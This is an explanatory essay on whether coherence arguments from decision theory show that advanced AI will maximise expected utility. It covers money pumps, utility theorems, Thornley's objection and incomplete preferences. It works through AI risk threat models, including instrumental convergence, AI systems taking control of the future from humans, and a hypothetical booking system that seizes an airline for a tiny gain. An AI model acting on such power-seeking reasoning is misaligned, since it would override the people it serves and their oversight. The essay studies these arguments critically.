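# Coherence arguments and the claim that advanced AI systems will not be coherent

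## Where coherence enters the case for AI risk

Coherence arguments come from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Their usual conclusion is that an agent with conflicting preferences can give away things it values and get nothing back. To rule out such losses, the agent must act as if it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. Writers on AI risk rely on these arguments when they predict that very capable AI systems will pursue goals consistently, including goals that nobody meant to give them. Critics reply that capable systems can do without such consistency, and that it is hard to achieve.

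### The basic case

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructed the argument for existential risk from AI out of conversations with people who work on the subject and some reading. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. "Superhuman" here means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The argument has three steps:

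1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If those systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they pursue will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control of it from humans.

The argument for the second step is that goals that are both useful and safe are hard to find, and that there is no known method for giving a system one particular goal. The third step allows for a fast route, in which AI systems improve themselves or invent decisive technology, and a slow one, in which they accumulate resources. Grace set out the argument to list its gaps, and concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but not overwhelmingly likely.

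Coherence belongs to the first step. A system is goal-directed, roughly, if it reliably brings about certain outcomes across varied situations, though authors differ on how strong the tendency has to be. Grace gives three reasons to expect it:

- Economic value. A user can hand a goal-directed system an objective and leave the strategy to it. A system without goals may do nearly the same mental work, but a person has to decide at each stage what to ask of it.
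- Training dynamics. Machine learning may produce goal-directed systems even when developers are not trying to build them.
- Coherence arguments. A system that is already somewhat goal-directed may become more strongly so over time.

These reasons do not obviously support the same kind of goal-directedness. Customers will pay for a system that gets the job done, whether or not it is single-minded. Grace says she does not know what kind of entity current training methods most naturally produce. Coherence arguments more specifically favour utility maximisation, the kind of goal-directedness that makes a large class of goals deadly in the second step.

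An earlier essay by the same author, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), reconstructs how people used to connect coherence to AI risk. They argued that whatever an agent cares about, it does best by assigning consistent numerical values to those things and maximising their expected sum. They also argued that highly intelligent agents that pursue goals are dangerous wherever their goals differ from ours, and concluded that advanced AI is dangerous. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) draws the weaker conclusion that nothing forces an advanced system to be coherent, but there is some pressure in that direction, of unknown strength.

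### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

A preference ranks one option above another. Decision theorists describe an option with uncertain results as a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability. An expected utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

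Suppose a travel-booking system assigns a utility of 10 to a passenger getting home today, 7 to getting home tomorrow and 0 to never getting home. A bus will certainly get the passenger home tomorrow, so its expected utility is 7. A flight has a 0.6 probability of getting the passenger home today and otherwise strands them permanently, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The system books the bus. If the flight's probability of arriving rises to 0.8, its expected utility is 8 and the system books the flight. At 0.7 the two options tie, so a utility of 7 means that the system values getting home tomorrow exactly as much as a 70% chance of getting home today.

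The scale itself is arbitrary. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) states the standard result, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: two utility functions represent the same preferences over lotteries only if one is a positive affine transformation of the other, meaning that one can multiply every number by the same positive amount and add a constant. Other transformations keep the order of the outcomes but can change what the agent chooses, as squaring does here:

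| Utilities | Today | Tomorrow | Never | Bus | Flight (0.6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 6 | Bus |
| Doubled, plus 5 | 25 | 19 | 5 | 19 | 17 | Bus |
| Squared | 100 | 49 | 0 | 49 | 60 | Flight |

An agent has preference coherence if some utility function, together with its beliefs about probabilities, represents all of its preferences. Some sets of preferences have no such function. If an agent prefers today to tomorrow, tomorrow to next week, and next week to today, then today would need a higher utility than itself. A trader could charge this agent a small fee for each swap around the circle, which is the simplest money pump.

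A single utility function can include several goals. The booking system could also give weight to price, comfort and the driver's working hours. Coherence requires only that it trade these off at consistent rates.

### Instrumental convergence

Many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as money, energy or its own survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. Grace illustrates how seeking the same means sets agents against each other. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both could get their wish if everything were a red cube, but both projects need energy, which is limited.

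A utility maximiser can find an action worth taking even if it is only slightly useful. Suppose the booking system assigns a utility of 10 to a passenger's arrival today and 0 to every other result. Its ordinary methods succeed with probability 0.95, and seizing control of the airline would raise this to 0.96, even after accounting for any drawbacks. Expected utility would rise from 9.5 to 9.6, and nothing in the utility function counts against the seizure, so the system seizes the airline.

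A looser tendency toward the same outcome has no such implication. A system built from routines that usually get passengers home might never consider taking over an airline, and might not act on the idea if it did. Grace points out that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so, and calls such systems pseudo-agents. *Contra strong coherence* goes further and argues that instrumental convergence itself needs rethinking for systems that are not strongly coherent, because it may appear in them in very different forms, if at all.

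Even for a perfect maximiser, the conclusion depends on its goal and circumstances. Grace notes exceptions for utility functions that are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. Taking over the world is also extremely hard and takes a lot of resources, so for most goals there may be better uses of the effort.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis into claims of increasing strength: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The risk argument needs the strongest claim. Thorstad's example is robbing a bank. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too. A person like this could be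 fully coherent. Coherence makes an agent consistent in what it trades away for power, but whether it would trade away human control depends on its utility function, which the second step addresses.

### Three meanings of coherence

Researchers use "coherence" for at least three properties that matter to this debate. The coherence arguments concern only one of them, preference coherence.

Long-horizon coherence is the ability to stay on one task or plan over many steps without drifting or undoing earlier work. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having language models run a startup for a simulated year, over hundreds of turns. The models could see only the last 20 turns and any notes they had written. In one typical failure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to take one task at a time, then accepted four on the next turn.

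*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts, as opposed to a consistent mistake. The score ranges from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose error comes entirely from variation.

One model can pursue a goal more effectively than another but have less coherent preferences. Two OpenAI models from early 2026, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, are an example. In the startup simulation, which began with $200,000, GPT-5.4 finished with more than $1 million on average and never went bankrupt in three runs, while GPT-5.4 Mini went bankrupt in two of its three. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the preferences of the same two models. They wrote each of 100 statements in seven versions, from least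 to most desirable, and had the models choose between each version and a fixed set of 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should never pick a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 met this standard in 58.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 Mini in 74.3%. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 Mini still scored higher, at 54.1% to GPT-5.4's 41.3%.

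The model that was much better at running a company had less consistent preferences. I would not infer a trade-off between ability and consistency from these numbers, because three runs per model is a small sample and choosing between statements is very different from managing staff and clients.

 They do suffice to show that a score on one test cannot stand in for a score on the other.

Error-incoherence is distinct from both. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that a broken model which gives the same answer to every question counts as extremely coherent on this measure, while an almost perfect model whose rare mistakes are scattered counts as extremely incoherent. A model's answers can also vary between attempts even if it has a stable ranking of the options. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a model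 of choice in which an agent has one fixed order of preference and follows it at least half the time for each pair of options. Such an agent often gives different answers to the same question, but a single utility function still represents its preferences.

Much of the dispute over coherent AI comes from conflating these properties. Hägele and colleagues describe the standard risk scenario as one in which systems "remain coherent optimizers over a long horizon", a phrase that combines preference coherence with long-horizon coherence. They measured error-incoherence and inferred from it that future systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The LessWrong critique accuses them of equivocating. One of the team conceded in reply that the word had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, added that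 the measure is separate from how self-consistent a model's successful attempts are. A reader of the critique conflated the properties in the other direction, thinking it absurd that agents might become less coherent as they become more capable, given how hard the industry is working to make them stay on task for longer. That point concerns long-horizon coherence and doesn't contradict the finding about errors.

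The properties may still be connected. *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of coherence. The first is the absence of waste and exploitability, which is close to preference coherence. The second is the way a mind's actions add up to large effects, which is closer to long-horizon coherence. The essay argues that enough of the second starts to look like the first, because a mind that can do extremely difficult things must have had some way of getting its parts to work together, and it would be a coincidence if that method stopped working at just the level the task required. This gives a reason, beyond the shared word, to expect long-horizon coherence to bring preference coherence, but it is a plausibility argument and doesn't estimate how much more consistent preferences become as ability on long tasks grows.

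### The two critical claims

One argument against assuming that advanced AI will be coherent is that capable systems need not be. Developers could get most of the useful work they want from systems that do not maximise any utility function. If so, we cannot infer that a system is a utility maximiser because it is very capable, and the first step of the basic case for AI risk needs other support.

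The other claim is that coherence is hard to achieve. Grace observes that exact utility maximisation is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models do not start out as optimisers, that training them to act as coherent optimisers is extremely difficult, and that this does not automatically become easier as models grow.

Neither claim shows how much coherence is dangerous. Humans fall well short of maximising utility, but Grace still judges them close enough to be alarming.

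## What money pumps and utility theorems prove

The coherence argument about AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that is not an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. These are courses of action that are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
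3. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will therefore behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales calls the two premises "exploitability" and "avoidance". Avoidance is a forecast about how training and competition will affect AI systems. Exploitability is supposed to follow from mathematics, and its defenders usually cite a family of "coherence theorems".

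### Omohundro and Yudkowsky

The argument goes back to *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that self-improvement would turn AI systems of any initial design into the rational agents of economic theory. Earlier decision theorists had started from axioms that a rational person ought to accept. In a talk that year (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007), Omohundro said that this was a weak basis for predicting an AI system, which might not obey the axioms, and that it was more convincing to show that disobeying them would leave the system worse off.

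Omohundro called these losses vulnerabilities, meaning ways of using up time, energy or other resources without gaining anything the agent values. Circular preferences are one source. Betting is another, since a bookmaker can sometimes arrange to win however the roulette wheel spins. Omohundro claimed that an agent with no vulnerabilities must act as an expected utility maximiser. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) added that self-improving systems would be driven to write down their goals as utility functions.

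The best-known version of the coherence argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, describes many theorems that all point to probabilities and expected utility as the way to avoid self-defeating behaviour. His conclusion about AI is more cautious than the title suggests. Perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but a powerful AI system will look coherent to humans if it makes no mistakes they can see.

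### Paying to go in circles

In Yudkowsky's first example, a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to receive a slice of mushroom.

1. A trader offers pineapple instead, for one penny. The customer prefers pineapple to mushroom and pays.
2. The trader offers to swap the pineapple for onion, free of charge. The customer accepts.
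3. The trader offers to swap the onion for mushroom, also free. The customer accepts.

The customer now has the same slice of mushroom and one penny less. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would have prevented this, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one consistent ranking over another.

The example assumes that the customer cares enough about pineapple to pay a penny for it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) assumes more generally that anyone who prefers one thing to another would still prefer it at some small extra cost. Without this assumption, people with circular preferences could protect themselves by never paying for anything.

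Foresight is a better defence. A customer who knew all three offers in advance would see that accepting the onion leads to mushroom, so they would decline the onion and keep the pineapple, which they did want to buy.

Gustafsson describes another scheme that works even against customers who think ahead. Suppose that the customer starts with onion. The trader announces three offers, and each one is available only if the customer declines the one before:

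1. Pay a penny, keep the onion and hear no more offers.
2. Swap the onion for pineapple.
3. Swap the onion for mushroom.

The customer reasons backwards. They would accept the mushroom if offered it, because they prefer it to onion. Declining the pineapple would therefore leave them with mushroom, and they prefer pineapple to mushroom, so they would take the pineapple. This means they will end up with pineapple unless they pay the penny. They prefer onion to pineapple, even at the cost of a penny, so they pay. They could have kept the onion for free by declining every offer.

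This is strong evidence against circular preferences, but it assumes that the customer decides at each stage by considering only what can still happen, a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability.

### Trading away three apples

Yudkowsky's second example has no circle of toppings in it. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades:

| Trade | Apples | Oranges | What an orange must be worth |
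|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 | |
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | At least 4 apples |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | At most 2 apples |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | At most 3 apples |

Alice ends up with three fewer apples and the same number of oranges. No exchange rate is consistent with all three trades, since an orange can't be worth both at least 4 apples and at most 2.

Even if each extra apple matters less to Alice than the last, her trades can't all have left her at least as well off as before. If they had, 5 apples and 1 orange would be at least as good for her as 8 apples and 1 orange.

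The example assumes that Alice wants fruit. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the trades make sense if she is trying to get rid of it. If an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7, her total rises from −23 to −21, then −18, then −17. An observer has to know what an agent cares about before calling its behaviour a loss.

An agent can also trade consistently without thinking in any particular way. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. If he succeeds, there is some price per life such that he funded the options that cost less per life and rejected those that cost more, apart from options too large for the budget. Robert might never have a number in mind, and might even think it wrong to put a price on life. Likewise, an AI system could behave as a utility maximiser without containing a utility function.

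### The four axioms

Pizza toppings and fruit involve no uncertainty. To get to expected utility, an agent also needs consistent preferences over lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that four conditions are enough. For any lotteries A, B and C:

1. Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
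3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C. Both gambles must give A and C some chance.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers a gamble with probability p of A and otherwise C to a gamble with probability p of B and otherwise C. This holds for every p greater than 0.

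The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x),

where L(x) and M(x) are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome x. The converse is also true: anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms.

The travel-booking system from earlier shows how the proof works. Its best outcome is getting the passenger home today and its worst is never getting them home. Continuity guarantees that at some probability, 0.7 in that example, the system is indifferent between the bus and the flight. That probability can serve as the utility of getting home tomorrow, on a scale from 0 to 1.

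Independence means that replacing "tomorrow" with the tied gamble inside any larger lottery doesn't change how the system ranks that lottery. Replacing every outcome this way turns each lottery into a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. The chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility, and the system prefers the lottery where that chance is higher.

### Independence and sticking to a plan

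Many people violate independence. Yudkowsky adapts a famous experiment, the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires

u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million),

and the second requires

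0.5 × u($1 million) < 0.45 × u($5 million).

Doubling both sides of the second line contradicts the first.

Yudkowsky shows how someone with these contradictory preferences can lose money. A switch selects either a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts on the $1 million. A coin flip will determine whether the player gets nothing or whatever the switch selects. Before the flip, the player is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands in their favour, they can now have a certain $1 million, which they prefer, so they pay another penny to move the switch back. They have paid two cents and the switch is back where it started. If the coin lands against them, they have lost one cent.

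The player could avoid this by moving the switch once and leaving it alone. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) defends this policy, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. The essay cites a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, who showed that independence follows if an agent both carries out its plans and chooses at each stage by considering only what can still happen. A resolute player carries out the plan but lets the whole original gamble guide the later choice, so Hammond's result does not apply to them.

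Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice fails as a defence against money pumps and that rational preferences must satisfy independence. But his argument is about what is rational, and it doesn't predict how an AI system will behave. If developers can train a system to stick to its plans, it can violate independence without losing money, even if sticking to those plans is irrational.

### Continuity and overriding priorities

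Continuity is the clearest gap in the exploitability premise. Gustafsson offers money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but only an "almost" money pump against agents that violate continuity.

Imagine a booking system that always minimises the chance of stranding the passenger and uses the expected price only to break ties. It prefers a $10 trip home to a $20 one, and prefers either to stranding the passenger. But it would rather pay $20 for certain than accept any gamble between the $10 trip and stranding, however good the odds. That violates continuity, so the system is not an expected utility maximiser. It satisfies the other three axioms, and it never pays for something it could have had for free.

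A critic could complain that this system would pay $10 to remove any risk of stranding, however small. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation because the system gets a lower risk for its money, so it has no guaranteed loss. Bales doubts that advanced AI systems would have to avoid it. A system that placed infinite value on some outcome would not necessarily give £100 to any stranger who promised to deliver it, because the stranger might be lying and the system would probably have better ways to spend the £100 in pursuit of that outcome.

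So the exploitability premise, taken literally, is false. This is little comfort to anyone worried about AI, because a system with one overriding priority is at least as single-minded as an ordinary utility maximiser. Bales suggests that the coherence argument could either drop continuity and use a more general model of the agent, or keep continuity as a simplifying assumption.

### Theorems about beliefs and dominance

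Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities in a lottery as given. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives them from the agent's preferences. Savage considered acts, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. Taking a flight, for example, gets the passenger home today if the weather is clear and strands them if there is a storm. If an agent's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's seven axioms, which include completeness and transitivity, the agent behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function and maximised expected utility. If it would rather bet on a storm than on clear weather for the same prize, it treats the storm as more likely.

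Savage used an informal dominance condition to motivate two of his axioms, as Baccelli and Hartmann describe in *The Sure-Thing Principle*. But that does not prove that anyone who violates the axioms will suffer a loss.

Savage's axioms do not guarantee that an agent prefers the clearly better of two acts. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (Shuo Li, 2026) reports a proof, joint with Jingni Yang, that some acts tie in expected utility with acts that dominate them. The proof divides an event with positive probability into an infinite list of pieces, each with probability zero, and improves the outcome on every piece by amounts that shrink toward zero along the list. The improvements on any finite number of pieces add nothing to expected utility, because those pieces together have probability zero. The improvements on the remaining pieces become arbitrarily small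 as that number grows, so the total gain is zero.

*Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the same failure. The failure depends on Savage's permissive setting, in which every set of states counts as an event and probabilities need only add up over finitely many disjoint events. When there are uncountably many states, the proof also needs an extra axiom of set theory. In standard probability theory, an infinite list of events that each have probability zero can't add up to a positive probability, so the failure doesn't occur. The result matters more for what people can claim based on Savage's theorem than for how a real AI system would behave.

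Dutch book arguments do involve losses, because a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses whatever happens. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone believes that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. In exchange for one apple, a trader promises them 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. The person values this offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept it and lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands.

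Inconsistent conditional probabilities are harder to spot. Suppose someone will buy or sell these three tickets at the following prices:

- 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.
- 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is thunder, with a refund if it doesn't rain.
- 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is both rain and thunder.

The last price should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. A trader can sell this person ten of each of the two expensive tickets and buy ten of the cheap ones. The trader then makes $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, with or without thunder.

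In general, an agent that will take either side of a bet at the odds it believes in can be made to lose for certain if and only if its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. A similar argument applies to how an agent should update its beliefs on new evidence. These results do not restrict what the agent wants, so the pizza customer's beliefs could still obey the laws of probability.

Cox's theorem also concerns beliefs but doesn't involve bets. It shows that if degrees of belief follow certain consistency rules, such as ending up the same whatever order the evidence arrives in, one can translate them into ordinary probabilities. For instance, odds of 3 to 1 translate into a probability of 0.75.

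Yudkowsky's essay names the complete class theorem, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, as the real argument for expected utility. Suppose the booking system assigns the following utilities to three routes:

| Route | Clear weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | 10 | 0 |
| Bus | 7 | 7 |
| Train | 5 | 6 |

The bus beats the train in both kinds of weather, so choosing the train is a dominated strategy and is never best, whatever the flight's chance of success. As before, the choice between the flight and the bus depends on whether that chance is above 0.7. Wald's theorem extends this pattern to rules for acting on observations: if no other rule dominates the agent's rule, the agent's rule maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

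The theorem derives the probabilities but assumes the utilities in the table. The entry *Coherence theorems* on Arbital, the explanatory website for which Yudkowsky wrote the 2017 essay, lists a numerical utility function among the theorem's assumptions. Cheng and Börgers prove a more general result of this kind in *Dominance and Optimality* (2023), and they also define dominance in terms of expected utility.

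### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, compared these results with the exploitability premise and found that none of them establishes it:

| Result | Is there a loss in it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | No | A reason to think that violating the axioms is costly |
| Savage | No | A reason to think that violating the axioms is costly |
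| Dutch books | Yes | Any restriction on preferences |
| Cox | No | Any restriction on preferences, and any cost |
| Complete class | Yes | Agents whose preferences are not complete and transitive |

Thornley also found gaps in Omohundro's attempt to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. Omohundro infers that an agent with no circular preferences can rank all its options. But for some pairs of options, such an agent may neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent between them. The derivation also leaves out continuity.

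The mistake is common, even among sceptics. *AI prediction case study 5*, which criticises Omohundro's forecast, still credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with showing that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility is exploitable. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) states the theorem correctly and calls it the classical coherence theorem. Levine then suggests that competition may favour utility maximisers, because an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade in a circle. That argument gives a reason to expect only transitivity, one of the four axioms.

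### Replies to Thornley

One reply is that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. Yudkowsky's looser definition covers theorems showing that if you are not "shooting yourself in the foot in sense X", you have coherence property Y. A commenter on Thornley's post found this definition perfectly reasonable and thought the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem obviously met it.

Thornley answered that it doesn't matter which results get the name. However one fills in X and Y, either there is no such theorem or it can't support the argument about AI. For example, X could be paying to trade in circles and Y could be having no circular preferences. This describes the pizza case fairly, but having no circular preferences is much weaker than maximising expected utility. If X is violating the four axioms, then Y can be expected utility maximisation, but nobody has shown that violating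 the axioms is self-defeating.

Thornley is right about this. Yudkowsky also acknowledges in a footnote that the essay's examples are only intuitive reasons to think that a coherence theorem should exist, not proofs.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a different defence in an earlier review of Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that people who know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem misunderstand the debate, because that theorem is not the main coherence theorem and may not be a coherence theorem at all. The important results, such as Wald's and Savage's, generally do not assume probabilities in advance. He reads them as showing that a system either acts as an expected utility maximiser under some probabilistic model or wastes resources.

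Wentworth has a point about probabilities, and an objection to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms doesn't automatically apply to every other result. But neither of the other two theorems shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or waste resources. Savage's theorem doesn't involve waste, and Wald's assumes a utility function from the start. The two can't simply be combined, because an agent that violates Savage's axioms may not have the utility function that Wald's theorem requires.

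Exploitability is more fairly treated as a conclusion that people argue for with money pumps. Thornley accepts that the complete class theorem supports a restricted version of this conclusion, for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. The booking system with an overriding priority shows that the restriction must also require numerical utilities. For other agents, each axiom needs its own money pump, and each pump relies on its own assumptions about how the agent plans.

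A money pump also shows only that a loss is possible. Gustafsson argues that this is enough for a theory of rationality, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whether they happen to meet a clever trader. But a forecast about AI also needs some reason to think that such losses will occur and that something will remove the preferences that cause them.

Completeness matters more here than the other axioms because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it. If an agent can safely have incomplete preferences, those arguments don't apply to it, and it is not an expected utility maximiser.

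## Whether avoiding exploitation requires complete preferences

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, and only one of them, indifference, is compatible with completeness. Completeness can seem too obvious to need an argument if we overlook the other. An agent facing two options has to choose something, so it may seem that it must prefer the first if it always takes the first, and must be indifferent if it sometimes takes each.

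### Indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley tests whether a lack of preference is indifference by making one option slightly better. If someone is indifferent, any small improvement or worsening of either option will create a preference. For example, someone who is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills will prefer the first pot if it gains a bill and the second if the first loses one.

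Suppose a collector has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may not change this, even though she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. If so, she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, which violates completeness.

No utility function can represent her preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, but the egg with a dollar must have a higher utility than the egg. Such preferences are common. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of someone who can't decide between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still can't decide when the mint has chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

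### A money pump that the agent can decline

Thornley credits the standard money pump against preferential gaps to the philosopher Ruth Chang and to Gustafsson, who discussed it later. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with a dollar less A−. The collector owns the egg, and a dealer tells her in advance about two offers:

1. She can swap the egg for the album.
2. If she does, she can then swap the album for the egg, at a cost of one dollar.

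She might accept the first offer, because she doesn't prefer A to B. She might also accept the second, because she doesn't prefer B to A−. If she accepts both, she has paid a dollar for an egg she already owned.

But her preferences don't require this. She can decline the first offer and keep the egg, or decline only the second and keep the album, and neither is worse for her than the egg she started with. The pizza customer with circular preferences, by contrast, wanted each swap. *Money-Pump Arguments* classifies the collector's case as a non-forcing money pump and points out that it would make a poor swindle, because the dealer might end up having traded an album for an egg.

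### Thornley's policy

The collector can rule out the loss by keeping track of what she has turned down. Under Thornley's policy, she never chooses an option if she strictly prefers one she turned down earlier. When she swaps the egg (A) for the album (B), she turns down A. She prefers A to A−, so she keeps the album at the second offer. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred A− to B.

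Thornley proves that the policy will never make an agent choose something it likes less than another available option if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

Suppose the agent can either take A or move on to a choice between B and C.

1. If the agent preferred A to both B and C, it would foresee a worse result from moving on and would take A. So if it moves on, it doesn't prefer A to both.
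2. Suppose the policy now makes it act against a preference. Then the policy must rule out one option, say B, and leave it with C, even though it prefers B to C.
3. The policy rules out B only if the agent prefers A to B.
4. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, so by transitivity it prefers A to C.
5. It therefore prefers A to both B and C, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning extends to longer series of trades.

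The proof fails without transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might turn down A in order to get C. The policy would then rule out B, which the agent likes less than A, and leave it with C, which it likes less than B. The other two assumptions are easier to grant. An agent that can't foresee an offer may lose out, but this is due to its limited foresight rather than its preferences. A utility maximiser with the same limitation could lose out too.

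### Gustafsson's defence of completeness

Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind, arguing that only what can still happen should guide the collector's choice. By the second offer, she no longer has the egg and can't change the fact that she once turned it down, so she may rationally take A−.

*Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free, and that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. Since the second choice is not irrational, the first must be. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person will do later, so the collector should refuse the first swap even if she would later keep the album.

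This precaution protects her from the first money pump, but Gustafsson designs another that exploits it. Suppose that her preferential gap is wide enough to survive a difference of two dollars. The dealer announces four offers, each available only if she declines the one before:

1. Pay $1, keep the egg and hear no more offers.
2. Pay $2, keep the egg and hear no more offers.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
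4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she declines all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. But she reasons backwards from the last one. She might accept or decline the fourth offer, so she could end up with the album minus $1. Declining the third offer therefore risks something worse than the album, with no chance of anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept it. That makes the second offer a choice between the album and the egg minus $2, and she might choose either. Declining the first offer therefore risks the egg minus $2, with no chance of anything she prefers to the egg minus $1, so she accepts it and pays the dollar.

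This money pump is forcing only for someone who can't count on her own later choices. Under Thornley's policy, a collector who has refused to pay $1 will not later pay $2, and one who has refused the album when it was free will not later pay for it. If she declines the first offer, she can then end up only with the egg or the album at no cost, so there is no risk she needs to pay to avoid.

The policy's weakness is that it rules out choices based only on what she has already turned down. At the first offer she has turned nothing down, so it does not forbid her to pay. It can also let her miss a gain. If the dealer would swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, the policy would still let her keep the egg and end up a dollar worse off than she could have been. Thornley later proposed a broader rule that handles both cases. The agent compares whole sequences of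 trades, discards any that ends in something worse than another would, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

Like resolute choice, both rules conflict with Gustafsson's view, but they require less of the agent. The player in the Allais example had to refuse a switch that they wanted to make, whereas the collector only has to choose a particular one of two options when she prefers neither to the other. For AI design, the important question is again whether developers can train a system to follow such a rule, as Thornley also argues.

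### Wentworth and Lorell's contract

Even if an agent can avoid losses without complete preferences, it might do better by completing them. Wentworth once argued that a system with incomplete preferences could be like a committee in which each member maximises a different utility function and can veto any trade. Such a committee can avoid exploitation even though no single utility function describes it. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded him that this was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) explain why in *Why Not Subagents?*.

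In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both of them prefer the new one.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

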